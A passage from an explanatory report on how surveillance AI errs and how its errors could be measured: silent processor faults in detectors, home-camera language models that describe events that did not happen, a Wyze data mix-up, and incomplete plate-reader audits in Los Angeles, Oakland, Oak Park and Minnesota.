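Error-correcting memory can commonly repair one flipped bit in a block. It can detect two but not repair them, and may then stop the program. The beam tests recorded up to 30% more crashes with error correction switched on. For an alarm system, a crash is usually better than an undetected error, if someone notices the crash and restarts the system.

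Lei and colleagues found a real bit flip in memory that the GPU's error correction had missed. The flip probably doubled a value from about −0.9 to −1.8, though this is uncertain because they print only 31 of the number's 32 bits. A limit on the neural network's internal values might not have caught the error either, since −1.8 can be a normal value.

To set such limits, developers run a sample of images through the detector and record the smallest and largest values in each layer. In use, the software replaces any value outside that range with zero or the nearest permitted value. Syed and colleagues used this method to restore a detector's AP from 81.6 to its original 86.9. They state in their abstract that it reduces the rate of faulty results to 0%, but in their detailed results the rate is still as high as about 3% for flips in the weights of DINO-DETR. The method would also not correct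 the zeros that made up half of the wrong values in NVIDIA's simulation.

Running the computation twice catches more errors, but a permanent fault may produce the same wrong answer both times on the same chip. The second run should therefore use another processor with identical software. A security system could save money by rechecking only the frames that cause an alert. At Willesden Green, that would have meant rechecking a few dozen frames a day instead of about 21 million. Rechecking only those frames would remove some false positives but would not find any missed detections.

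For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a detector's work, there is a cheaper check. In this example, A and B are tables of numbers and the processor has to calculate A × B:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    A × B = 19 22
    3 4        7 8            43 50

Sums of the rows of A × B:    41 and 93
Sums of the rows of B:        11 and 15
A multiplied by those sums:   1×11 + 2×15 = 41
                              3×11 + 4×15 = 93
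```

Both methods should give 41 and 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 54, the first row adds up to 73 instead of 41, and the check fails. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the full multiplication takes a billion individual multiplications, and the check requires only a million more. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check has to allow small differences and can miss small errors.

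ByteDance's system combines such checks with calculations that training already repeats. It recalculates suspicious results during idle moments, and it slowed training by only 0.86%. A detector inside a camera might have less idle time, and the method would need adapting to its software.

A self-test gives the processor an input whose correct output is known. Meta (2025) tests all its machines every 45 to 60 days, so a fault that begins at a random time can go untested for three or four weeks on average. In the study by Lei and colleagues, a manufacturer's thorough diagnostic took hours and identified only two of eight faulty machines, though these machines were unusually difficult cases because they had already passed earlier stress tests. Zheng and colleagues found that standard tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. They had more success repeating the exact work during which an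 error had occurred.

A camera could apply the same idea by processing a stored set of its own daytime and night-time frames every night. At ten frames a second, 100 frames would take ten seconds. The test would reveal a badly damaged chip, but not one that makes two errors in a billion calculations of one particular kind.

### The unknown rate in installed cameras

Nobody appears to have published a rate of silent processor faults for installed cameras. The beam researchers gave only relative error rates, to protect commercially sensitive information. Fault-injection studies start from a fault that has already occurred, so they do not measure how often faults occur. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) used the kind of small processor that can run beside a camera, but it introduced faults into the images, not the processor.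 It used more than 350,000 images altered to show effects such as fog, blur and camera failures.

Data-centre figures can't establish how often camera processors develop faults. ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million hours, or one per 2.7 million hours. At that rate, a city with 1,000 processors running continuously would get about three faulty ones a year. But a chip in a metal box on a pole is exposed to summer heat and winter cold, and may have no error-correcting memory. It is also much smaller and uses far less power than a data-centre GPU, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. Many small processors also run detectors with 8-bit whole numbers, in which a single bit flip can change a value by at most half the available range, so the results for 32-bit numbers may not apply to them.

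Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in the field, calls measuring the rate of silent errors "a contradiction in terms". These errors are even harder to notice in camera systems, because detectors also make many mistakes on healthy processors, so a guard who dismisses a false alert has no reason to suspect the chip.

An operator could look for faulty chips by saving the exact pixel values the detector received for each false alert and running them through the same software on a different processor. If the alert appears again, the detector or its software is the more likely cause. If it disappears, the original processor needs testing. Saving a recompressed image instead of the original pixel values could change the result.

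## Home cameras that describe events that did not happen

The software in the earlier cases chose from a fixed set of answers, such as "gun" or the characters on a plate. Many home cameras now send their owners a written description of what happened, which can include an object, action or motive that the footage does not support.

### From "motion detected" to a sentence

For years, home camera alerts reported little more than movement. The American camera maker Wyze introduced written descriptions in early 2025 and sells them as part of a $19.99 monthly package, according to *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Amazon (2025) announced a similar feature, Video Descriptions, for its Ring cameras in June 2025 and had extended it to more regions by August 2026.

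Ring says its software describes only the main subject and action. One of its sample alerts, quoted by iClarified, is "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway." "Peering into" is an interpretation, since the people might be looking at their own reflections.

A Ring alert comes with a short animated preview, according to BGR's *Your Ring Camera Has An AI Description Feature (And It's Pretty Creepy)*, so the owner can check the text against the picture. Other features act before anyone has checked the description. T3's *Your Ring doorbell just got an AI upgrade* describes one that plays a spoken warning when the software finds something suspicious. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* (2026) explains that Google lets customers start household routines when its Gemini model recognises an event on camera, so a mistaken description could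 turn on every light in the house.

### The reported errors

Kristi Buckley was at work in Houston when her Wyze camera sent an alert that her neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the brake lights of the neighbour's car. She has received the false fire alert again since then, and a long reflection in her window produced the message "Tornado sighted."

Tauf Chowdhury, a Ring customer on Long Island, received an alert about "a dark-colored bear", but the video showed a raccoon. In Florida, a camera from Blink, which Amazon owns along with Ring, identified Vanessa Soderstrom as a brown bear while she was sweeping in brown clothes. When she stood up quickly, it reported a person jumping from a roof.

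Some errors suggest that the training footage came mainly from the United States. Digital Camera World's *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife* suggests this is why a Ring camera in Britain identified a European badger as a skunk. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* describes an Australian whose Google cameras kept reporting cats as raccoons, which do not live wild in Australia. He had set that country as his location, so the software either did not use this setting or gave it too little weight.

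Dave Crosby, a co-founder of Wyze, told the Journal that the descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with customer feedback, but that the models still have "billions of unique scenarios" to learn. A Ring spokesman said descriptions may occasionally be imprecise. Neither gave an error rate, and Ring did not disclose how many customers use the feature.

The error rate can't be estimated from these anecdotes. Wyze says it has more than 13 million users. If one million of them received ten descriptions a day and 99.9% were correct, 10,000 descriptions a day would be wrong, which is more than enough to provide the examples in a newspaper article. But descriptions that were correct only 80% of the time would also be "usually accurate", and each of those customers would then receive an average of two wrong ones a day.

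A single accuracy figure would also combine trivial errors, such as calling a badger a skunk, with alarming ones, such as a false fire alert that may lead to an emergency call.

### How frames become a sentence

A vision-language model typically describes a clip in four steps:

1. Software selects some of the frames, for example one per second, and shrinks them.
2. An image encoder divides each frame into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers.
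3. Another part of the model converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product:

P(sentence) = P(word 1 | frames, instruction) × P(word 2 | frames, instruction, word 1) × …

The probability of each word in the description depends on the frames, the instruction, the words already written and the language patterns the model learned in training. If the frames are dark or ambiguous, those patterns have more influence on which word the model chooses.

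Suppose the model has written "The neighbour's house is" and the possible continuations have these invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| on fire | 0.40 |
| lit by a red light | 0.35 |
| dark except for a car | 0.25 |

The harmless continuations have a combined probability of 0.60, but a model that always picks the single most likely continuation writes "on fire", which has a probability of 0.40. The alert doesn't include that probability. A detector with a score of 0.40 for "fire" and a threshold of 0.50 would have reported nothing. Once the model has written "fire", words such as "flames" and "smoke" also become more likely, whether or not the image shows any.

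Models also add details based on what usually occurs together. The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) gives the example of models that describe a person dancing with a dog because people and dogs often appear together. In another test, a model may report that a watermelon breaks when shot, although it stays whole in the video.

Actions can also happen between frames. If Soderstrom was crouching in one frame and upright in the next, the model had to infer the movement in between. Motives are never visible. Wyze's researchers collected clips from the company's user forum and found that owners sometimes claimed an intent that the video could not establish, as in the caption "a thief on my porch". Wyze and Ring use customers' responses to improve their models, and if those responses contain similar guesses, the models may learn to make them too.

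### Tests on video

Researchers call this kind of invented content hallucination. One test, VideoHallucer, pairs a basic question about a video with one about something that isn't in it. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses 976 such pairs on 948 videos and counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Random yes-or-no answers would therefore score 25%, and a model can't do well by answering yes to every question.

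The same paper uses EventHallusion, a set of 397 videos. Rare events occur throughout 109 of them, and 193 mix rare and common events. The other 95 come with questions that suggest an event the video doesn't contain. In another part of the test, models describe videos in their own words. This is closer to a camera alert, but another language model grades the descriptions and can make mistakes. *CounterVid* (2026) describes a larger test, VidHalluc, which has about 5,000 videos and covers the order of events, changes of scene and confusion between actions.

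*OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,118 clips from home cameras. The researchers, who work for Wyze, wrote 2,254 questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best model, the best downloadable model, and a small model.

| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
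|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the subject | 78.5 | 55.3 | 37.0 |
| Counting | 66.1 | 46.5 | 27.4 |
| Order of events | 65.7 | 43.2 | 30.5 |
| Cause of an event | 86.3 | 63.3 | 55.2 |
| Intent | 87.2 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| All ten tasks | 81.2 | 57.9 | 46.4 |

Even the best model named the wrong subject in about one question in five. This figure is not an error rate for Wyze's alerts, because the researchers chose difficult clips and wrote wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. The models also had to choose from four options and could not invent other events, so the test could miss an error like the house fire.

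Three of the tested models had helped draft the questions, including GPT-6 Astra, which came second. Nine people checked the facts against the videos, but the wording may still favor those models. The high score for intent is also limited evidence of how well a model would write alerts, because each question supplies context that a model writing an alert has to work out from the footage. For example, a question about why a bird keeps diving at a hedge already identifies the subject as a bird.

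*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an older test, makes false alarms easier to study. It tested whether six models from 2023 and 2024 could tell if each of 1,203 home-camera videos showed anything abnormal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, after the researchers gave it a list of rules and had it review its first answer. It flagged 82% of the abnormal videos (recall), and 80% of the videos it flagged were abnormal (precision).

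More than half of these videos were abnormal, a far higher share than a porch camera would record. The published figures imply that the model raised a false alarm on about 25% of the normal videos. At that rate, if one clip in 1,000 were abnormal, only about one alert in 300 would be correct. Newer models are probably much better, but even a false alarm rate of 1% would give about ten false alerts for every true one.

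Some of the mistakes came from missing context. A dog jumping around a person may be playing with its owner or fending off an intruder. Even a model that describes the scene correctly can't distinguish the two without information about who lives there.

Surveillance footage gives similar results. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, tested four small models on clips labelled as fights or as normal. Each model described a clip, and a separate program chose the label that best fitted the description.

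| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False positive rate with blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 86.3% | 20.5% | 31.0% |
| VideoLLaMA-3 | 83.3% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| NVILA | 82.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 82.3% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

Gemma-3 had the highest accuracy but raised more than twice as many false alarms as VideoLLaMA-3. In a separate test on crime footage, adding a few examples to the instruction improved accuracy on average but tended to increase false positives. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

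### A second model as a check

Some vendors propose using a vision-language model to check a detector's alerts. *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system in which a detector raises an alert, the model answers a specific question about the footage, and only confirmed events reach a person. NVIDIA, which sells the software, claims that this "drastically" reduces the burden on security staff but gives no figures.

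The idea is reasonable because many false alerts at Willesden Green came from situations a detector could not interpret, such as a parent following a child through a ticket gate. A model that can describe the whole scene might recognise some of these situations.

The benefit of having a second model check the detector's alerts depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model, tested alone, wrongly passes 10% of harmless events. Out of 1,000 harmless events, the detector sends 100 false alerts to the checker.

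| Relation between the errors | False alerts the checker passes | Share of all harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 of 100 | 1% |
| Checker fails three times as often on images that fooled the detector | 30 of 100 | 3% |
| Both fail on the same images | 100 of 100 | 10% |

If the detector and the checker fail on the same images, the checker removes none of the false alerts. A supplier that tests the checker on ordinary footage will measure the same 10% in all three cases, so it has to run the checker on the detector's own false alerts to find out which row applies.

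Models from different companies can make errors on the same videos. The three best models in Zhao and colleagues' results came from three different companies, and each was wrong on 21–23% of the 1,203 videos. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 1% of the videos, or 12. The three agreed on 781 videos and were right on 91.2% of those, so all three were wrong on about 69.

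That comparison may overstate the problem. The set includes 91 videos that the human annotators found ambiguous, and some of the shared errors may be disagreements about the label. A detector and a vision-language model also differ more than three vision-language models that follow the same rules. But both receive the same footage, and if a gun takes up only five pixels, neither has more detail than the other. A checker might well have approved the image from Kenwood High School, as Omnilert's own monitoring staff did.

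A leading question such as "Is this person holding a gun?" may also make a model more likely to answer yes, which is why EventHallusion includes misleading questions. An operator could instead ask "What is this person holding?" and compare the answer with the detector's label.

A checker can also reject real events. If the first stage and the checker each recognise 90% of real events and their errors are independent, only 81% pass both. If they miss the same events, 90% pass. Shared errors therefore let more true alerts through, as well as more false ones. For a gun alarm, an operator might prefer to let the checker change an alert's priority but not delete it.

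### Genuine pictures sent to the wrong homes

Accurate images can also mislead a home camera's owner if they come from the wrong camera. On 16 February 2024, some Wyze customers opened their app and saw images from other people's cameras.

Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) explains that a failure at Amazon's cloud service disconnected Wyze cameras for several hours. When the cameras came back online together, they overloaded a recently added third-party caching library, which stores copies of frequently used data so that software can fetch them quickly. The overloaded library mixed up device and user identifiers and connected some data to the wrong accounts.

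About 13,000 users received thumbnails from other people's cameras, and 1,504 tapped on them. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but a few opened a recorded video. In a follow-up on 19 February, Wyze (2024) said that live streams were not affected and that the incident involved slightly less than 0.25% of its users, counting both those who received pictures and those whose pictures were sent to others. CBS News (2024) reported the same numbers but took them from Wyze, so its report does not independently confirm them.

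Wyze did not explain in either statement why heavy load made the library confuse identifiers. The company removed the library, added another check before a user can open an event video, and stopped using cached data to determine who owns each camera. It said it would test any replacement under extreme load.

A better detector or description would not have prevented this fault, because the pictures were genuine but were assigned to the wrong homes, as when a plate is read correctly but matched to the wrong record. A customer will probably notice a stranger's porch in a thumbnail, but might not notice a misdirected written alert, because a sentence such as "A person is standing at the front door" would fit almost any house.

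## Why Los Angeles could not count its plate readers' errors

A driver, a camera owner or a safety officer noticed most of the errors described so far. These cases show how errors happen, but calculating an error rate requires a record of what followed every alert. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) keeps such a record for the plate readers inside its patrol cars. In 2026 the inspector general of the civilian commission that oversees the department tried to use it but could not establish how often the alerts were right.

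*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, covers August and September 2025. The Los Angeles Police Department has nearly 2,000 plate readers from three suppliers. Axon's are inside about 1,500 police cars. Motorola's are on 140 car roofs, 160 poles and seven trailers, and Flock's are on 138 poles.

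| What the review counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plate readings by the department's cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Alerts from cameras inside police cars | 50,183 |
| Different plates in those alerts | 5,911 |
| Alerts recorded as "no action taken" | 4,575 |
| Alerts whose recorded action did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Correctly read plates on vehicles that proved not to be stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered without incident | 337 |
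| Stolen plates found on other vehicles | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |

The alerts averaged about 820 a day, or one every two days for each car. Each plate caused between eight and nine alerts on average.

### How one event becomes several records

When an alert appears on a patrol car's computer, officers can mark the reading as correct or incorrect. They can then choose an outcome from a list that includes "arrest – felony", "not stolen" and "vehicle recovered/towed/impounded". If they choose nothing, the software records "no action taken".

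That default makes the largest category almost useless. It combines alerts where officers checked the plate and decided not to pursue the car with alerts where they were busy, could not turn round safely, or were outside their own car and never heard the alert. It can also include alerts where officers dealt with the car but forgot to record it.

The software accepts only one outcome per alert, so if officers recover a stolen pickup and arrest its driver, they cannot record both under the same alert. Several patrol cars may also respond to the same alert, and each car's camera then reads the plate and creates its own entry. Roof cameras add another alert for the same plate, but their software does not record outcomes.

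| Source of the alert | What the officers did | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Camera inside car A | Stopped the pickup and arrested the driver | "Arrest – felony" |
| Roof camera on car A | The same | No outcome |
| Camera inside car B | Waited for the tow truck | "Vehicle recovered/towed/impounded" |
| Camera inside car C | Blocked the road and made no entry | "No action taken" |

Anyone counting these entries will see an arrest, a recovery and an alert that police ignored, and can't tell from them that all three were the same event.

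The inspector general checked only one outcome, arrests, against body-camera video and written reports, and the results give some idea of the size of the problem. The log contained 85 arrest entries of various kinds, while the video and reports showed 68 stops, at which officers arrested 74 people. The review describes no similar check of the 161 vehicles that were not stolen.

The categories also add up to more than the total number of plates. The 4,575 alerts without action, the 1,182 with a wrong action and the 161 for vehicles that were not stolen add up to 5,918, seven more than the 5,911 plates. Adding the recoveries, the stolen plates and the arrest stops brings the sum to 6,347. Some plates must therefore appear in more than one category, and the review does not show which.

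The count leaves out misreads. According to the review, officers confirmed the reading in all 5,918 cases, which taken literally would mean that the cameras made no mistakes. That is hard to believe, because most alerts in Roseville were misreads and the review itself acknowledges that cameras misread letters, numbers and states. The review does not say how many alerts officers marked as incorrect.

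The inspector general recommended a standard procedure for documenting stops that begin with an alert. The police commission approved this and his other recommendations on 14 July, according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026).

### Three percentages from the same 161 vehicles

The 161 vehicles can support very different error rates, depending on the number they are compared with.

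| Compared with | Share | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 498 resolved cases (337 recovered and 161 not stolen) | 32.3% | Cases without a recorded result resemble those with one |
| 5,911 different plates | 2.7% | Every plate without a recorded result was still wanted |
| 50,183 alerts | 0.3% | The same, and each repeated alert counts as another success |

The 32.3% comes closest to measuring how often police who follow up a stolen-car alert find that the car is not stolen. But officers did not choose at random which alerts to follow up. If a thief drives off before the patrol car can turn round, the stolen car is missing from the recoveries, which makes the share of errors too high. The share is too low if officers record nothing when they quickly learn that a car is back with its owner, as they may do. It also depends on the choice of categories, and falls to 28.4% if the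 68 arrest stops were separate from the 337 recoveries and also count as correct alerts.

The 2.7% is only a minimum. The share would be 2.7% if police still wanted all the vehicles in the 4,575 alerts marked "no action taken", and 80% if they wanted none of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the log does not show where between them the true share lies.

The 0.3% figure mostly reflects how often cameras read the same plates. If officers parked beside a stolen car and their cameras read its plate 50 times, the error rate would fall even though nobody had found another stolen car.

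### Correct readings of outdated records

In the 161 cases, the camera correctly read a plate that was on the hot list, but the entry was wrong, often because nobody had removed it after the owner got the car back.

California's justice department maintains the main database of wanted vehicles, where an entry stays until the agency that made it removes it. An LAPD unit works day and night to enter and remove the department's own entries for stolen vehicles, but it cannot remove another agency's. The county sheriff's department keeps a separate list, whose entries never expire automatically. Entries that LAPD officers add by hand to their own list expire after three days. This short limit prevents old entries from accumulating, but it also deletes the plates of cars that are still missing.

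Even a prompt correction may take time to reach the cameras. Oakland's plate-reader policy, reproduced in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), requires police to download the general hot lists at least once a day and states that the original lists may change more often. If an agency removes an entry at nine in the morning and the next download runs at midnight, the cameras can send alerts for that car for another 15 hours.

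A few outdated entries can cause a large share of the alerts, because a recovered car is back in daily use while a stolen one may be in a garage or dismantled. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries, and 100 of them are outdated because the cars have been recovered. If half of the recovered cars pass a police camera in a given week, they produce 50 false alerts. If one in 100 of the other 9,900 cars does, they produce 99 true ones. The outdated entries make up 1% of the list but cause 34% of the alerts.

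LAPD said in response to the review that such cases generally result from delays outside its control, when another police force or the vehicle's owner is slow to clear a plate, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. That fits the way the state database works. But LAPD also enters and removes vehicles itself, and the review does not break down the 161 cases by the agency that made the entry, so it does not show how much of the problem the department could fix alone.

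Rental cars appear repeatedly in the Institute for Justice's list of incidents. In Hercules, California, in 2018 and in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022, police detained people in rented cars that had been stolen and recovered but never removed from a hot list. A customer who rents such a car probably doesn't know about the theft and has no reason to carry proof that the car was recovered.

The outcomes recorded in Los Angeles came from Axon's cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's on poles. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave 32.3% as the error rate of Flock's cameras, possibly because LAPD uses Flock's software to search Axon's stored readings. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* correctly describes accurate matches with bad records and warns against blaming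 Flock alone.

404 Media also wrote that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, and CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* calls the cases traffic stops. Many probably were, but the review says only that later investigation showed the vehicles were not stolen. Officers could have learned that from a phone call about a parked car. According to the review, officers used "high-risk" tactics, in which they draw their weapons and order people out of a car, at 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, but it gives no such figure for the 161 cases.

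According to KESQ, the department said its work with Flock ended because of concern about how Flock uses and protects the data. The agreement lapsed on 11 July, a day after the review's date, and this timing encouraged the idea that errors were the reason.

### Errors that leave no evidence

A better log would let auditors estimate the share of alerts that were correct (precision), but not the share of passing wanted cars that the cameras flagged (recall). When a misread keeps a stolen car's plate from matching the hot list, the system sends no alert, so no officer has a reason to look at the picture.

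Auditors also lose evidence when the operator deletes the images. Oakland deletes its images after 30 days, and *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers* (Johnson, 2025) gives the same period for Oak Park, Illinois, where Johnson is police chief. Minnesota law allows at most 60 days for data unconnected to an active investigation, though someone facing a criminal charge can ask police in writing to preserve data that may prove their innocence. Short limits keep records of drivers' movements from being stored for years, and an audit would not have to weaken that protection much. An auditor could draw a random sample every week, record whether each reading was right, and delete the images on schedule.

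Los Angeles does not have this problem, because it keeps its readings for five years and officers can search Axon's and Motorola's readings for two years. Its auditors could still compare photographs from August 2025 with the stored plate numbers.

Some evidence is missing because the software was not designed to record it. In early 2026, Flock tried to explain how police outside California had gained access to plate data from Ventura County. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "earlier limitations in technical logging" made some causes impossible to determine. That case involved access rather than accuracy, but the same gaps in logging would prevent an engineer from tracing a false alert to a particular software version or hot-list download.

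### How many checks an audit needs

Suppose an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen photographs with their readings and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, since a sample can miss rare errors by chance. If each reading has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

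(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 checks and no errors, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000, an auditor needs 30,000 checks with no errors. If the sample contains errors, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n for one error and 6.3 ÷ n for two, where n is the number of checks.

| Checks | Upper limit with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
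|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

Checking 30,000 photographs at five seconds each would take one person about 42 hours, roughly a week's work. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 21,000 misreads among the 210 million readings in Los Angeles.

The rule assumes that the sample is random, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the checker catches every error. Thirty thousand photographs from one well-placed camera in good weather would be little evidence of the error rate at other cameras. If the checker notices only half the errors, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

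Measuring common errors takes far fewer checks. If 7% of plates are misread, as Flock's figure of 93% accuracy implies, a random sample of 1,000 photographs will usually give an estimate within 1.6 percentage points of the true rate. Checking them would take less than an hour and a half and would provide the misread rate missing from the Los Angeles review.

Outdated entries need a different check, because the photograph can't reveal them. An auditor could pick 400 of the 5,911 plates at random and ask the agencies that listed them whether each vehicle was still wanted at the time of the alert. If the agencies keep a history of their entries, the result should be within five percentage points of the true share of outdated entries, which would narrow the possible range from 2.7–80% to about ten points.

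### Looking where errors are likely

A purely random sample spends most of its checks on clear, easy plates. Auditors can find more errors with the same effort by dividing the readings into groups by confidence score and checking some from each group. They then have to weight the results by the size of each group:

estimated errors = sum over all groups of (readings in the group × share of checked readings that were wrong)

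In this example with invented numbers, an auditor checks 500 readings in each of three groups.

| Confidence score | Readings | Wrong among 500 checked | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900,000 | 5 (1%) | 9,000 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 100 (20%) | 18,000 |
| Low | 10,000 | 300 (60%) | 6,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 405 of 1,500 | 33,000 (3.3%) |

Without the weighting, the auditor would report that 27% of readings were wrong, because difficult plates make up a far larger share of the sample than of ordinary traffic.

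The high-score group still needs many checks. Five errors in 500 checked readings are consistent with anything from about 3,000 to 21,000 errors among the group's 900,000 readings, a much wider margin than in either of the other groups. A filter based on the score would also miss these errors.

For a gun detector, auditors can extend the method to detections that fell just short of triggering an alert. If the software keeps these detections, a reviewer can check them for real guns. This review will miss any gun the software did not detect at all, so the auditor also needs random frames or planted tests.

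### Planted tests

In a planted test, the auditor creates an event with a known answer and checks whether the system reports it. Police could put the plate of one of their own cars on a test hot list and drive the car past the cameras 100 times, by day and night and in rain. If 90 passes trigger an alert, recall is about 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 82% to 95%. A random sample of readings is a poor way to measure recall because it contains so few wanted cars. If one reading in 5,000 belongs to a wanted car, a sample of 30,000 contains about six.

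The staff could use the same car to test the hot list. Once they remove its plate from the list, they can measure how long the cameras keep sending alerts. That would separate delays in distributing the list from delays in correcting the original record.

Planted tests are only as realistic as their designers make them. A clean police car with a new plate will give a better result than an old pickup with a bent one. Dispatchers and patrol officers must also know about the test, or the driver may face the kind of armed stop the audit is meant to help prevent.

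### Oakland's million alerts

A large number of alerts can reveal little about errors, as in Oakland, California. The annual police report published by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission gives 638,747,333 plate readings and 1,099,837 hot-list alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 alerts a day. Spending two minutes on each alert would take officers about 100 hours a day.

Stolen plates and stolen vehicles accounted for 653,566 of Oakland's alerts, or 59%. The police department has switched off notifications for both because it lacks the staff to respond, and it is waiting for Flock to offer a way to turn them on only in quieter hours. Nobody checked these alerts, so the totals don't show how many were misreads or outdated entries.

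Police logged 425 outcomes in Flock's software, one for about every 2,600 alerts. Flock calls these outcomes "success stories", and they include arrests, recovered vehicles and investigations in progress. They are poor evidence about errors because an alert that led officers to the wrong car has no obvious place among them.

Oakland's policy also requires officers to document every stop that follows an alert, including the reason, the time and the result. If the police published those entries, with a separate code for misreads and outdated records, residents could count how many stops were mistaken.

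The department audits plate-reader searches. Staff drew 500 search records at random and removed four that the software had generated itself. Of the remaining 496, 488 included a case or incident number and all named a crime. These records show that officers gave a reason for searching, but the auditors did not set out to test whether the plates were read correctly.

### Oak Park's 32 stops

Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, had only eight Flock cameras, but its police had to report every resulting stop to a citizens' oversight committee. According to *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024), the cameras scanned more than five million plates from August 2022 to April 2024, and police made 37 stops, 32 of them for vehicles reported stolen. In 15 of those 32 stops (47%), the vehicle was not stolen and the state's records were out of date.

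Someone recorded a result for every stop, so this is an error rate for completed stops, which Los Angeles could not produce. With only 32 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 30% to 65%. Every driver and passenger in the 15 mistaken stops was Black, apart from one case in which police did not record race. The committee had received no complaints about these stops, so an audit based on complaints would have missed them.

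The rate still doesn't apply to all alerts, because the 37 stops exclude drivers who fled, most of whom were probably in stolen cars. Wednesday Journal (2024) reports that in the year to June 2024, eight of 17 drivers fled when police tried to stop them. If drivers had fled in the same proportion throughout, the 32 stops would correspond to about 60 attempted stops, and 15 errors would be 25% of those.

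Most alerts led to no attempted stop. Oak Park police received nearly 30,000 alerts in 2024, including 1,728 for suspected stolen vehicles, according to the Wednesday Journal. The committee recorded no stops in the first four months of that year and two in the last six months, Wednesday Journal (2025) reports. The police refused the committee's repeated requests for the results of investigators' searches, including false positives. The village ended its contract with Flock on 5 August 2025, according to Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2022).

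The Institute for Justice says Oak Park is the only place it has found that regularly published such errors. The institute's own list can't be used to work out how often errors occur, because it doesn't include a count of correct stops. The institute's article mentions 27 cases, but the list below it has grown to 37 entries, one of which is the Roseville review rather than a stop. The list also excludes cameras mounted on vehicles, so none of the 161 Los Angeles cases would qualify. Its descriptions also need checking, because the institute attributes both Range Rover stops to misreads when the cause was an incomplete hot-list entry.

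### Audits required by law in Minnesota

Minnesota requires every police force with plate readers to arrange an independent audit every two years. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated License Plate Readers*, the auditor checks the rules on access and determines whether the data are properly classified, how police use them, and whether police delete them on time. If the state finds a pattern of serious violations, the force must switch off its readers.

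Accuracy is covered only through a cross-reference to a general data law that police must follow. As quoted in the Minnesota Legislature's *HF474*, a 2013 bill, that law requires "procedures to assure that all data on individuals is accurate, complete, and current". The Minnesota Data Practices Office told police in Fridley that their 2024 audit had verified compliance with "data accuracy" procedures. A force can have such procedures without anyone measuring how many plates its cameras misread.

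The published audits do not report any such measurement. Minnesota Security Consortium's *Hopkins Police Department 2026 ALPR Audit (Flock System)* (2026) covers policy, deletion, access, sharing and logs for 14 cameras and finds the police compliant throughout. It also concludes that they used the system as an "effective law enforcement tool", but gives no figures for recovered cars or mistaken alerts. LOGIS's *City of Minnetonka Police Department Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Biennial Audit* (2026) does not list reading accuracy among its elements either.

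Minneapolis came closest to counting errors, because its city auditors had direct access to the plate-reader system and examined images and data themselves. But the City of Minneapolis's *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report* (2026) describes only tests of legal compliance. The auditors found that the police had no documented process for evaluating their supplier's performance. They listed mainly weak security and unauthorised access as risks, and recommended that the police review independent reports on the supplier's controls.

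These audits address the real danger that officers can misuse plate data to follow people. But a police force could pass one and still make mistaken stops like the one in Plymouth, Minnesota. The law already requires a public log of the number of plates read and the number of matches in each category. If police also had to record how many matches officers checked and how many proved wrong, the existing audits could cover accuracy at little extra cost.

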